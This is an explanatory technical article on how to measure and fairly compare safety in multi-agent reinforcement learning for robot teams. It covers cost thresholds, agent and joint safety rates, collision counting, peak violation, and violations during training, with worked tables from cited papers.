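# Metrics and fair comparison protocols for safe multi-agent reinforcement learning

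## Safe multi-agent reinforcement learning and what is compared

Safe multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several decision-makers learn by trial and error to complete a task together without colliding or violating other safety constraints. Its applications are mostly in robotics, such as warehouse fleets, drone swarms, and vehicles on a shared road. Researchers run most experiments in simulation and a few on real machines.

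In a simulated warehouse, four robots each have to carry a parcel across the same floor. Each robot is an agent. Many times a second, it observes part of its surroundings, such as its own position and the robots nearby, and picks an action, such as accelerating to the left. The rule that turns its observations into actions is its policy, usually a neural network. After every step, the simulator returns a reward, a number that rises as the parcels get closer to their destinations. An episode is one run, from the starting positions to the last delivery or the time limit, and the return is the sum of its rewards. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the policies over millions of steps to raise the return. During testing, the policies stay fixed while the experimenters run them from a set of starting positions and record what happens.

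Reward alone does not measure crashes. A robot trained only on reward will learn to squeeze through a gap that another robot is about to enter if doing so speeds up its delivery. The environment therefore emits a second signal, the cost, whenever something unsafe happens, and the methods in this field differ mainly in how they use it.

Training and testing also differ in the information available to each robot. In a simulator, the training algorithm can use the position of every robot, typically to estimate how good the team's situation is. On the real floor, each robot has only its own sensors and perhaps some messages from its neighbours. The usual compromise is centralised training with distributed execution, in which the algorithm learns from information about the whole team but each finished policy needs only local information. Some papers call this "decentralised" execution. Centralised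 training takes a lot of memory, which can limit the size of the team. In *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*, Zhang, So and colleagues (2025) could not train more than 16 agents at once on their hardware. Distributed execution partly makes up for this limit, since a policy they had trained with 8 agents still kept 99.5% of agents safe when they ran it on 512 at the same density.

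### The constrained Markov game

The standard model comes from Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*. A Markov game consists of a set of agents, the states the world can be in, the actions open to each agent, and the probabilities with which one state follows another. At step $t$ the world is in state $s_t$, each agent $i$ takes an action $a^i_t$, and all agents receive the same reward $R$, which depends on the state and on the joint action $\mathbf{a}_t$. The team wants a joint policy $\pi$ that maximises the expected discounted return

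$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. What makes the game a *constrained* one is that each agent $i$ also has cost functions $C^i_j$ of its own, each with its own threshold $c^i_j$, and the joint policy must satisfy

$$J^i_j(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t C^i_j(s_t, a^i_t)\Big] \le c^i_j$$

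for every agent and every cost. A joint policy that does so is *feasible*. The problem is to find the feasible policy with the highest return.

The team shares a reward, but each agent has its own cost. Suppose each of four warehouse robots has a cost threshold of 1. A policy that gives the first robot an expected cost of 2 and the other three an expected cost of 0 is infeasible, even though the team's total of 2 is below the combined threshold of 4. The robots' problems are still linked, because an agent's cost depends directly only on the state and its own action, but all the agents' actions affect the next state. Gu and colleagues give the example of a car that runs a red light, which may endanger nobody at that moment but may disrupt traffic and cause an accident a little later.

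Discounting gives later violations less weight. Gu and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.99$ with episodes of 1,000 steps or more, so a violation at step 300 weighs about a twentieth as much as one at the start. This makes little sense for counting crashes, so many experimenters report the plain sum of costs per episode, even when the formal definition uses a discounted sum.

The cost of some safety violations cannot be divided among agents, as when three robots push one large payload into a shelf. For such cases, *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) gives the whole team a single cost and a single threshold. It sums the cost without discounting, so a late violation counts as much as an early one.

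### Average cost and zero violation

The inequality above limits an average. If each collision has a cost of 1, the threshold is 1 and the discount is ignored, a robot that collides exactly once in every episode is feasible, and so is one that has no collisions in nine episodes and ten in the tenth. Both are equally safe under this model, which may be reasonable for wear on a gearbox but is much less so for a robot that works near people.

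Zhang and colleagues argue that real robots need zero constraint violations. For each agent, they define a function $h_i$ of the agent's observations that is positive when the agent is unsafe. For two round robots, $h_i$ is roughly twice the radius minus the distance between their centres. They therefore require $h_i \le 0$ for every agent at every step, with no averaging over steps or episodes. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) also sets hard constraints that must hold at every time step.

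A middle position is to limit the probability of failure, which *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) describes alongside the other two. If the first crash ends the episode and has a cost of 1, the expected undiscounted cost equals the probability of a crash, and the threshold is the accepted level of that risk. According to the survey, the limit on expected cost is the most common formulation and the every-step constraint is the strictest.

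In theory, limiting the expected cost to zero is the same as forbidding all violations, because costs are never negative. But some training methods fail in practice when the threshold is set to zero.

### The methods

**Collision penalties.** The oldest approach subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward for each violation, then trains as usual. The results depend on the penalty's weight. Zhang and colleagues tried three weights on a task where simulated robots must pass through a narrow corridor and cover a set of goals. The team left one robot behind under the smallest weight, while the robots stayed safe but ignored the goals under the largest. A penalty does not guarantee safety in training or in testing, and Kushwaha and colleagues make the same point about weighted sums of reward and cost in general.

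**Lagrange multipliers.** Here training sets the weight. The algorithm maximises return minus $\lambda$ times the excess cost, and after each round it updates the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \alpha\,(J_C - d)\big),$$

where $J_C$ is the current expected cost, $d$ the threshold and $\alpha$ a step size. Too much cost, and $\lambda$ rises; cost to spare, and it falls. MAPPO-Lagrangian, from Gu and colleagues, adds such multipliers to MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimisation), a widely used method that ignores cost. For single agents, theory offers convergence in the long run to the best safe policy, under suitable conditions. That is a statement about where training ends, and about average cost. Along the way the policy can exceed the threshold, since excess cost is what drives the multiplier up. With a threshold of zero, as Zhang and colleagues point out,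 $J_C - d$ can never be negative, so $\lambda$ can only grow, and the updates to the policy grow with it until training becomes unstable. (The right settings for MAPPO-Lagrangian are themselves in dispute.)

**Constrained trust-region updates.** MACPO (multi-agent constrained policy optimisation), also from Gu and colleagues, updates the agents one after another in random order, using a trust region to limit how far each policy may move in one update. Each agent takes the step that most improves the estimated return while keeping its estimated cost under the threshold, accounting for the agents that have already moved. Gu and colleagues proved that, in an idealised version that starts from a feasible policy, the return never falls from one iteration to the next and every agent's expected cost stays within its threshold throughout training. Lagrangian methods lack this guarantee. The practical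 algorithm replaces exact quantities with samples and linear approximations, so it can leave the feasible set, in which case it takes a recovery step that only lowers cost. Zheng and colleagues note that these practical updates do not guarantee safety on every trajectory. The theorem does not guarantee this either, because it limits only expected cost.

**Safety filters.** A filter, or shield, sits between the policy and the motors and replaces an unsafe action before the robot carries it out. Engineers usually build it before training begins, so it can rule out all violations during both training and testing, but this guarantee depends on the accuracy of the filter's model of the world. Zhang and colleagues note that designing a valid filter requires expert knowledge, that methods for constructing one automatically scale poorly, and that filtered robots may deadlock, each holding still to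 avoid the other. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the whole team's safety requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for claims such as "these two robots never occupy the same cell", and works with local obligations for individual agents.

Zhang and colleagues designed their own method, Def-MARL, for the zero-violation problem, using its epigraph form. Let $J$ be the negative of the team's return and $h$ the worst violation by any agent at any step. The original problem is to minimise $J$ subject to $h \le 0$. The epigraph form is to find the smallest budget $z$ at which some policy achieves both $h \le 0$ and $J \le z$. Training handles the inner part of this problem by learning a policy that minimises $\max(h,\ J - z)$ for randomly drawn budgets. At execution, each agent solves the outer part by searching for the smallest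 budget that its own learned safety estimate allows, then follows the policy for that budget. Because $z$ is subtracted rather than used as a multiplier, the updates do not grow uncontrollably as they can with $\lambda$.

Def-MARL's safety guarantee covers the finished policy but not training, and it holds only if training has found the true optimum, a limitation the paper acknowledges. In six simulated tasks with three agents each, between 97.9% and 99.0% of agents stayed safe for the whole test episode. This is a strong result, but between 1% and about 2% of agents still violated safety constraints under a method that defines safety as zero violations.

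### The test environments

The multi-agent particle environments most closely resemble the warehouse floor, with discs moving across a plane toward goals while trying not to touch. Zhang and colleagues modified six of these tasks, adding fixed obstacles to four. They also flew three small drones in the corridor task, and the drones safely covered all their goals from each of 16 starting arrangements. *CAMAR* (2025) is a newer, similar benchmark with continuous movement, designed for hundreds or thousands of agents.

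In Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo, which Gu and colleagues built on a physics simulator, the agents are mostly parts of one robot. In the Ant tasks, each agent controls some of the joints of a four-legged walker in a corridor, and the environment returns a cost of 1 at any step where the body is within 1.8 m of a wall or has toppled over. In the HalfCheetah tasks, the robot incurs a cost when it is within 9 m of a moving bomb.

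Safe Multi-Agent Robosuite, by the same group, divides the joints of robotic arms among agents, whose tasks are lifting, stacking and fitting a peg into a hole. In the lifting task, the agents incur the cost when a gripper is within 2 cm of the table. The project page for *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Robot Control*, the later journal version of this work, adds a third suite in which one robotic hand passes an object to another while one of its fingers must stay within a limited range of motion.

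*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) offers eight multi-agent velocity tasks, in which several agents again share one body. The agents earn reward for moving faster, and the safety constraint is a speed limit. In another set of tasks, two hands throw and catch a ball, with a cost when finger joints leave their permitted range.

In much of this literature, a "violation" involves no contact, and often no second robot. None of the MuJoCo costs records one agent hitting another. Good results there show that several controllers can respect a limit on the body they share, but they are weak evidence that separate robots can avoid each other on a warehouse floor. In the drone flights, a rival controller's "collisions" were cases where drones entered each other's safety radius without touching.

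### What "safer" leaves open

Suppose a paper reports that method A is safer than method B. The results of Zheng and colleagues give an idea of how much that can hide. In their transport task three agents push a payload past a circular obstacle to a goal. They compared MAPPO, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian with their own method, SafeDiSTL, a Lagrangian method that divides the shared cost among agents according to how strongly each one's action affected the violation. With one obstacle, they found (in percent of test episodes, mean and standard deviation over six training runs):

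| Method | Reached the goal | No violation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 75.7 ± 13.7 | 10.4 ± 3.8 | 8.8 ± 4.4 |
| MACPO | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 9.1 ± 3.9 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 33.9 ± 4.8 | 33.4 ± 2.5 | 7.0 ± 3.7 |
| SafeDiSTL | 42.2 ± 9.7 | 82.0 ± 5.9 | 35.6 ± 9.6 |

Which method counts as safer can depend on the measure, so a claim about safety has to name the measure it uses. MAPPO-Lagrangian is clearly safer than plain MAPPO by the share of episodes without a violation, which is three times as high. MAPPO is slightly ahead by the share of episodes that are both safe and successful, though that gap is well within the spread between runs. With three obstacles, the ranking of MAPPO-Lagrangian and the new method, SafeDiSTL, also depends on the measure. MAPPO-Lagrangian avoided violations in 21.2% of episodes against 17.4% for SafeDiSTL, but SafeDiSTL had more episodes that were both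 safe and successful (3.5% against 2.2%). These gaps are also small compared with the spread.

A comparison also has to state whether it measures safety during training or after it. In the 2021 experiments of Gu and colleagues, MACPO reduced its safety cost steadily, while MAPPO-Lagrangian met the constraint less exactly early in training and then settled in the safe region. Such early violations can break robots that learn on a real floor, but they do no damage in a simulator, where only the finished policies matter.

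That ordering also does not carry over to other conditions. Ji and colleagues ran their own implementations of both algorithms on the velocity tasks. MAPPO-Lagrangian's average cost was below the threshold in all seven tasks for which they list results, while MACPO's was above it in four, by 3% to 30%. The two studies do not contradict each other, because they used different tasks and code, but neither shows that MACPO is generally safer than MAPPO-Lagrangian, or the reverse.

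Zheng and colleagues matched many conditions across methods. In the transport task, every method trained for 15 million simulation steps with six seeds and faced the same 500 starting positions for each number of obstacles. The one remaining difference was that SafeDiSTL computes how each action affects later violations by differentiating through the simulator's equations of motion, which the three baselines do not use. Their table supports the claim that, after equal simulated experience and with the equations of motion available only to SafeDiSTL, its final policies kept the payload clear of a single obstacle in 82% of test episodes, against 33% for MAPPO-Lagrangian.

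## Costs, collision rates and safety rates

The 82% that Zheng and colleagues found for SafeDiSTL is a share of test episodes. An experimenter could also use the same recordings to calculate the average cost, the number of contacts or the depth of the worst contact and, if each agent has its own constraint, the share of agents that were safe. These measures have different denominators and support different claims, and the ranking of two methods can reverse when the measure changes.

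The formulas below are for a trained policy that controls $N$ agents in $K$ test episodes. Episode $k$ lasts $T_k$ steps, and $c^i_{k,t}$ is the cost to agent $i$ at step $t$. Costs that agents incur during training need a separate count.

### The measures and the claims they support

The *mean episodic cost* of agent $i$ is the sum of its costs over an episode, averaged over the test episodes:

$$\bar C_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t=1}^{T_k} c^i_{k,t}.$$

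Apart from the missing discount, mean episode cost estimates the quantity that a constrained Markov game limits, so it is the right measure of whether a policy meets its cost threshold. Ji and colleagues divide it by the threshold and treat any ratio up to 1.00 as compliance. They used a threshold of 25 to compare implementations of single-agent algorithms. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, a ratio of 0.84 then means an average of 21 unsafe steps per episode. Even a ratio that rounds to 0.00 can mean almost one unsafe step in every eight episodes.

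The sum also depends on how long a step lasts. In the standard MuJoCo tasks, a control step lasts 0.05 seconds. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built versions of these tasks with variable step lengths in *Safe Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form*. At a cost of 1 per step, one second too close to a wall adds 20 to the sum with the standard step and 100 with a 0.01-second step, even though the robot does the same thing.

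*Violations per time step* avoids that problem. Let $v^i_{k,t}$ be 1 if agent $i$ is in violation at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. The rate is

$$\frac{\sum_k\sum_t\sum_i v^i_{k,t}}{N\sum_k T_k},$$

the share of their time that agents spend in violation. It suits harms that grow with exposure, such as an overheating motor or a congested road. Zheng and colleagues use a close relative in their traffic task, where agents control how many vehicles enter a central region, and report how long the region stays above its limit. Under SafeDiSTL that time was 0.3% of what it was under MAPPO. The weakness of a per-step rate is that safe idling dilutes it. If four warehouse robots finish their deliveries by step 100 and then stand still, extending the episode to 200 steps halves the rate.

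*Collisions per episode* counts each contact once, from first touch to separation, however many steps it lasts. If episode $k$ has $M_k$ collisions, the average over $K$ episodes is $\frac{1}{K}\sum_k M_k$. Dividing this by the number of pairs of agents, $N(N-1)/2$, gives *collisions per pair*. The count per episode supports claims about how often someone has to separate robots, and the count per pair supports claims about how well two robots avoid each other, provided that every pair has a similar chance of meeting.

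The *agent safety rate* appears as a formula in Zhang, Bastani and Kumar (2019), in *MAMPS*. Let $\delta_{k,i}$ be 1 if agent $i$ stays safe for the whole of episode $k$ and 0 if it does not. Then

$$\text{agent safety rate} = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\delta_{k,i}.$$

The safety rate estimates the chance that a randomly chosen robot gets through an episode unharmed. MAMPS is a safety filter that simulates, before each step, whether every robot could still brake to a safe stop, and takes over the robots that need it. Over 500 episodes with four robots and four obstacles, a policy trained with a collision penalty kept fewer than half of the robots safe. With the filter, every robot was safe in every episode.

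The *joint safety rate* replaces the average over agents with a product, so that a single unsafe agent spoils the episode:

$$\text{joint safety rate} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\prod_{i=1}^{N}\delta_{k,i}.$$

The joint safety rate is the chance of a run without any incident, which is what the operator of a whole fleet needs to know. It can rank methods differently from the agent safety rate. Suppose two methods each run ten robots for 100 episodes. With the first method, all ten robots crash in ten of the episodes, so both rates are 90%. With the second, one robot hits a shelf in each of 40 episodes, so the agent safety rate is 96% but the joint safety rate is 60%.

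Some constraints have no agent safety rate. In the navigation task of Zheng and colleagues, four agents must stay in communication, which means the longest link in the shortest network joining them may not exceed 3.325 m. If a link grows too long, the violation belongs to the whole team, so the experimenter replaces the product with a single 0 or 1 for each episode.

*Peak violation* measures depth. With a function $h_i$ that is positive when agent $i$ is unsafe, as in Def-MARL, the peak of an episode is

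$$P_k = \max_t \max_i h_i(t).$$

Peak violation supports claims about how bad the worst moment gets. SafeDiSTL trains on the positive part of such a peak, which it computes by adding up the increases in a running maximum. If a payload overlaps an obstacle by 0, 2, 1, 5 and 3 cm at five successive steps, the running maximum is 0, 2, 2, 5 and 5 cm. The increases are 0, 2, 0, 3 and 0 cm, which add up to the peak of 5 cm. An ordinary per-step cost would add up to 11. Peak violation therefore ignores how long violations last and how many there are.

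An invented example shows how much the measures can differ. Two policies each control four warehouse robots for 100 episodes of 300 steps, and a robot incurs a cost of 1 for every step it is in contact. Under policy A, one robot scrapes a shelf for two steps in every episode, overlapping it by 1 cm, and each robot does this in 25 episodes. Under policy B, there is no contact in 99 episodes, but in the other one all four robots jam together in a line for 50 steps, overlapping by up to 20 cm.

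| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean episodic cost per agent | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Violations per time step | 0.17% | 0.17% |
| Collisions per episode | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Agent safety rate | 75% | 99% |
| Joint safety rate | 0% | 99% |
| Worst peak violation | 1 cm | 20 cm |

Mean cost does not distinguish policy A's constant scraping from policy B's one rare pile-up, and both policies would meet a threshold of 0.5. Policy B is far better on both safety rates. Someone who has to pay for the pile-up might still prefer A, but only the last row of the table supports that choice.

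One remedy is to report the distribution of episodic costs as well as their mean. Ji and colleagues did this for costs during training, sorting them into bands from strongly safe to strongly unsafe. Among single-agent algorithms, a Lagrangian method (PPO-Lag) spent more of its training in both extreme bands than a trust-region method (CPO), whose costs stayed closer to the threshold.

### Counting one collision

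A collision between two robots can count once or twice, depending on the metric. In the MAMPS experiments, the training penalty is computed over pairs, so two robots that collide incur one penalty between them, the same as a single robot that hits an obstacle. But the agent safety rate counts both robots as unsafe. Suppose four robots run for 100 episodes, and ten of those episodes have one collision each. The agent safety rate is 97.5% if all ten collisions are with shelves and 95% if all ten are between robots. The joint safety rate is 90% in both cases.

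When two robots collide in a constrained Markov game, each usually incurs its own cost, so the team total counts the collision twice. A paper that reports "collisions" should state whether it counts contacts or robots in contact.

The denominator can matter even more. Du, Gou and Cai (2025), in *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System*, used the number of collisions as the cost, with a threshold of 1 per agent per episode. They trained their method, SS-MARL, separately for teams of 3, 6 and 9 robots, on a floor whose area grew in proportion to the team. They give a test cost of 7.00 for the nine robots and describe the constraint as satisfied, which is possible only if 7.00 is the total for the team. On that reading, the results for the version in which all robots share one network are:

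| Robots | Cost per episode, whole team | Per agent | Per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.06 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 4.11 | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| 9 | 7.00 | 0.78 | 0.19 |

When the team grows from three robots to nine, safety gets more than three times worse, slightly worse or more than three times better, depending on the column. Cost per agent is the fairest of the three measures here. The floor grows with the team, so each robot has about as many neighbours as before, and most of the additional pairs are far apart and never meet. Collisions per pair would be more informative if the floor stayed the same size, because each robot would then have more encounters and the aim would be to measure how well it handles each one.

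Du and colleagues also ran the three-robot policy with 96 robots and report fewer than five collisions per agent. The training threshold was 1, and the longer test episodes (200 steps instead of 100) would only justify raising it to 2. Five collisions per agent would add up to 480 per episode for the whole team.

Many simulators end the episode at the first collision, so they record one collision both for a policy that causes a single light bump and for one that would set off ten crashes in a row. *Graph-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Time-Varying Topology* (Xiao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) ends trials this way and counts a trial as a failure if any robot collides or the team runs out of time. Without the safety filter, 31 of 100 trials ended in a collision under the most lenient definition of reaching a goal. It is unknown how many collisions those trials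 would have had if they had continued.

If an episode ends at its first collision, collisions per episode equals the share of episodes with a collision, which is 100% minus the joint safety rate. Ending episodes this way also inflates the agent safety rate. Suppose two of eight robots collide at step 20 of every episode. The other six count as safe although they never had to survive the remaining steps, so the agent safety rate is 75% for a policy that has never completed an episode. The joint safety rate is the better choice when episodes end early, because it does not count agents as safe for steps that never took place.

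### What team size does to a safety rate

When the Def-MARL policy trained with 8 agents controlled much larger teams, the agent safety rate hardly changed, but a similar rate means many more unsafe agents in a larger team. With $N$ agents and an agent safety rate of $p$, the average number of unsafe agents per episode is $N(1-p)$. If agents failed independently, the joint safety rate would be $p^N$.

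| Agents | Agent safety rate | Unsafe agents per episode | Joint safety rate if independent | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 99.8% | 0.06 | 94% | 93.6% to 99.8% |
| 128 | 99.6% | 0.5 | 60% | 48.8% to 99.6% |
| 512 | 99.5% | 2.6 | 8% | 0% to 99.5% |

Zhang and colleagues measured only the first two columns. The others are calculated from them, and the fourth relies on an assumption that is certainly false. The fourth column is also sensitive to small errors. Raising or lowering the agent safety rate at 512 agents by its standard deviation of 0.3 points changes the 8% to about 36% or 2%.

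Collisions are not independent. When two robots collide, both become unsafe at once. A crash can also block an aisle and force others to swerve. In an illustration from the MAMPS paper, one robot brakes for an obstacle and ends up in the path of the robot behind, which then has to brake too. Since all the agents run the same policy from the same crowded starting arrangement, a situation that makes one fail may well make its neighbours fail too.

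For the same average number of unsafe agents, more episodes are free of violations when failures cluster. Suppose every violation at 512 agents were a collision between two robots, and collisions occurred independently. An average of 2.6 unsafe agents would then mean about 1.3 collisions per episode, and the joint safety rate would be about $e^{-1.3}$, or 28%, instead of 8%. Larger clusters would raise it further.

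The range in the last column holds whatever the dependence. An episode that is not jointly safe contains at least one unsafe agent and at most $N$. The share of such episodes therefore cannot exceed $N(1-p)$, the average number of unsafe agents, and cannot be smaller than that average divided by $N$, which is $1-p$. Hence

$$\max\big(0,\ 1-N(1-p)\big)\ \le\ \text{joint safety rate}\ \le\ p.$$

For a given agent safety rate, the joint safety rate is lowest when failures are spread over as many episodes as possible and highest when all the agents fail together. With three agents and an agent safety rate of 97.9%, the lowest Def-MARL result in the six small tasks, the joint safety rate must be between 93.7% and 97.9%, so it matters little which rate the paper reports. With 512 agents, the agent safety rate barely constrains the joint rate.

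The Def-MARL table is good evidence that what each robot learned among 8 agents still works for that robot among 512. Showing that all 512 robots can complete a run without an incident also requires the joint safety rate, which can be computed from the same episodes.

### Severity, near misses and minimum distance

Both safety rates count a slight collision the same as a severe one. Wang and colleagues recorded two costs in their particle tasks, and only the second reflects severity. The first is a fixed 10 for any overlap, while the second grows with the depth of the overlap. For each obstacle, let $\delta$ be the sum of the two radii minus the distance between the centres, so that it is positive when the bodies overlap. This second cost adds $10\,\delta$ when there is overlap and $0.25\,\delta$ when there is none.

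In the second part of that formula, $\delta$ is negative when the robot is clear of the obstacle. An overlap of 0.1 adds 1 to the cost, and four steps at a clearance of 1 subtract the same amount, so a long safe drive could cancel a deep collision in the episode total. Wang and colleagues avoid this in their headline measure, which counts an episode as violating if the constraint penalty is positive at any step. A measure of average severity should set the negative values to zero before averaging.

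Overlap between simulated bodies is an imperfect measure of damage. Real robots are solid and can't overlap, and the harm to people and machines depends mostly on how fast they collide. A simulator can record the relative speed at first contact just as easily, and that number is more useful for claims about physical harm.

Negative values of $h$ are also worth keeping because they record near misses. For round robots of radius $r$ with centres $d_{ij}$ apart, the *minimum distance* of an episode is $d_{\min} = \min_t \min_{i<j} d_{ij}(t)$, and if robots are the only hazard, the peak violation is $2r - d_{\min}$. A peak of −2 cm means that the closest pair passed with 2 cm to spare. SafeDiSTL's episode cost replaces every negative peak with zero, so passes with 2 cm and 2 m of clearance both have zero cost. That is reasonable for training, but it discards near misses, which are far more common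 than collisions in a good policy and give earlier warning. It is useful to report the share of episodes in which the clearance fell below, say, 1, 5 and 10 cm.

Many papers count near misses as violations. In MAMPS, two robots are unsafe when their centres are closer than $2r + m$, where $r$ is the robot's radius and $m$ is a safety margin. With a radius of 0.1 and a margin of, for example, 0.05, the threshold is 0.25, so robots whose centres pass 0.24 apart are in violation even though they don't touch. The HalfCheetah tasks use a much larger limit of 9 m, and the cost is 1 at every distance from there to contact. Either choice is acceptable, but a wider margin lowers safety rates even when the robots move in the same way, so two papers' rates are comparable only if their margins match.

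To make training robust to errors, Zhang and colleagues shift $h$ in Def-MARL so that it jumps from −0.5 to 0.5 at the boundary. A peak value of the shifted $h$ is no longer a distance, so the experimenter has to calculate the distance from the robots' positions.

### How recent papers name their rates

The names in the literature do not reveal the denominator.

| Source | Its term | What it counts | Equivalent |
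|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, MAMPS | Probability of safety | Agents safe for a whole episode | Agent safety rate |
| Zhang and colleagues, Def-MARL | Safety rate | Agents safe for a whole episode | Agent safety rate |
| Zheng and colleagues | Constraint satisfaction rate | Episodes without a violation | Joint safety rate |
| Wang and colleagues | Violation rate | Episodes with any violation | 100% minus joint safety rate |
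| Xiao and colleagues | Collision rate | Trials that end in a collision | 100% minus joint safety rate |
| Du and colleagues | Cost | Collisions, per step and agent in training and apparently per team in testing | Mean episodic cost, after conversion |
| Ji and colleagues | Normalised cost | Mean episodic cost divided by the threshold | Mean episodic cost |

If 512 agents fail independently, a policy with a "safety rate" of 99.5% per agent has a "violation rate" of about 92%, where a violation is an episode in which at least one agent fails. The same policy can therefore look like one of the best or one of the worst in the field, depending on which rate is reported.

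### Judging by a threshold or by zero violations

Safety rates arguably penalize older methods such as MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian for doing what they were designed to do. A policy that collides exactly once in every episode can meet its cost threshold and still have a joint safety rate of 0%.

This problem can arise in practice, because an algorithm that maximises return can often gain more by using its full allowance. Du and colleagues trained two robots with thresholds of 1 and 6 collisions per 100-step episode. In each case the average cost during training settled near the threshold, and the policy with the looser threshold took shorter and riskier paths. They describe the threshold of 1 as so strict that an agent "could not even tolerate a single collision", but this is wrong because the threshold limits the average number of collisions and does not ban them.

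Def-MARL is based on the opposing argument that real robots always need zero violations. "Always" is too strong, since a road network can tolerate some minutes of congestion and a robotic finger can probably tolerate a few degrees of extra bend. For robots that share a floor with people or other expensive robots, though, the argument seems right about what the buyer needs, because a person who is hit does not benefit from the collision being within budget.

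The two sides are partly arguing about different claims. The claim that one algorithm solves constrained Markov games better than another is about expected cost, so a fair test first compares each agent's mean episodic cost with the threshold, then compares returns. If the claim is that a policy is fit to run near people, incidents are what matter, and every method should be evaluated on the joint safety rate, whatever its training objective. If MAPPO-Lagrangian meets its threshold but has a poor joint safety rate, the algorithm reached its target, but the target was wrong for that use.

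A cost threshold can also be unfair to more cautious methods. When any cost below the threshold counts as compliance, a method that aims for zero cost gets no credit for the extra safety and may lose on return. In one single-agent task of Ji and colleagues, where a four-legged robot must keep to a speed limit, CUP had a normalised return of 0.55 and a cost of 0.94 times the threshold, while PPO-Lag had a return of 0.54 and a cost of 0.22 times the threshold. CUP ranks higher under the benchmark's convention because its return is 0.01 higher, even though its cost is more than four times as high.

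An experimenter who wants to make a claim about incidents can still compare older methods fairly by setting a positive cost threshold for near misses. This is better than a threshold of zero, which can make Lagrangian training unstable. For example, if a robot incurs cost whenever it comes within 20 cm of another, a policy can reach the threshold without any collisions.

The strict standard of keeping every agent safe in every test episode is achievable, at least in small tasks. Def-MARL has a setting that controls how cautiously each agent interprets its own safety estimate. In a task where three agents line up between two landmarks, the safety rate was 100% at the most cautious value, 98.6% at the value used elsewhere in the paper, and 93.4% with no caution. Task performance was about 9% worse at the most cautious value than at the usual one, but this difference was much smaller than the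 spread between runs.

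## Collisions during training

A policy can keep every robot safe in testing even if the robots crashed thousands of times during training. Whether those crashes count against the method depends on where they happened.

### Simulators and real machines

A simulated collision wastes only computer time, but when real robots collide on a warehouse floor, the impact may bend an axle, and someone has to separate them before training can continue.

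In *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, Ni and Kamgarpour (2026) let an algorithm violate constraints freely in simulation but require every policy it tries in the real world to be feasible. Their work is mostly theoretical and concerns a single agent. The algorithm first trains in a simulator on many variants of a task, for example with different friction, then continues learning on an unknown variant in the real world. The simulated phase produces one cautious policy that is feasible for all the variants and a set of near-optimal policies for particular variants. The real-world phase starts from the cautious policy and gradually mixes in better ones. The feasibility guarantee holds with high probability and limits only an expected value.

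In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) wanted training itself to be safe. They acknowledged that most training took place in simulators, but expected simulators to fall short for problems such as interaction with people, so training would move into the real world.

Both positions imply that violations matter once real machines are learning, so the disagreement is mainly about how much learning will happen on real machines. The case for simulation is strong for robots that share a floor only with each other, because wheels and shelves are much easier to simulate than people. If researchers claim only that a method's final policy is safe, simulated crashes during training should not count against it. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) follow this logic in *CRAX*, a single-agent benchmark that ranks methods by the final policy's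 reward and cost and puts violations during training in an appendix. Researchers who claim that the learning itself is safe have to report training violations, even simulated ones, because these stand in for damage to real robots.

### Four measures

Let $M_k$ now be the number of collisions in training episode $k$. *Cumulative violations* after $n$ episodes are

$$V(n) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} M_k,$$

which measures the total damage from a training run. *Violations per episode over time* are the average over the last $w$ episodes,

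$$\frac{V(n) - V(n-w)}{w},$$

plotted against $n$. The curve shows when the collisions happened and whether they were still becoming rarer when training stopped.

The *cost rate* is the average cost per step over the whole of training:

$$\frac{\sum_k \sum_t \sum_i c^i_{k,t}}{\sum_k T_k}.$$

Ray and colleagues proposed the cost rate for single agents. They wanted it to cover everything the agent did during training. Separate test episodes would not be enough, since experimenters usually run them without the random actions that cause many collisions. For a team, the formula adds up the agents' costs, and dividing by $N$ gives the rate per agent.

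*Violations before success* is $V(n^*)$, where $n^*$ is the first episode at which the team's performance reaches a set level and stays there. It measures how many collisions occur during training before the policy is usable.

These measures can rank the same methods differently. Suppose two methods each train for 10,000 episodes of equal length and reach the required performance at episode 2,000. Under method A, the robots collide once in each of the first 1,000 episodes and never again. Under method B, they collide once in every tenth episode throughout training. Both methods end with 1,000 collisions and the same cost rate. However, A has 1,000 collisions before reaching the required performance, and B has 200. At the end of training, A averages no collisions per episode, and B still averages 0.1.

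If the cost threshold is 0.1 collisions per episode, B also complied throughout, whereas A had ten times the allowed collisions for the first 1,000 episodes. A is still the better choice for anyone who trains in a simulator and wants a final policy without collisions.

### Filters that act from the first episode

In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021), ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues measured how many collisions a safety filter, or shield, prevents during training. They built their shields from a coarse model of the floor and a safety rule written in temporal logic. A single shield for the whole team required too much computation with more than two agents on their grid maps, so for four agents they divided the floor into blocks, each with its own shield.

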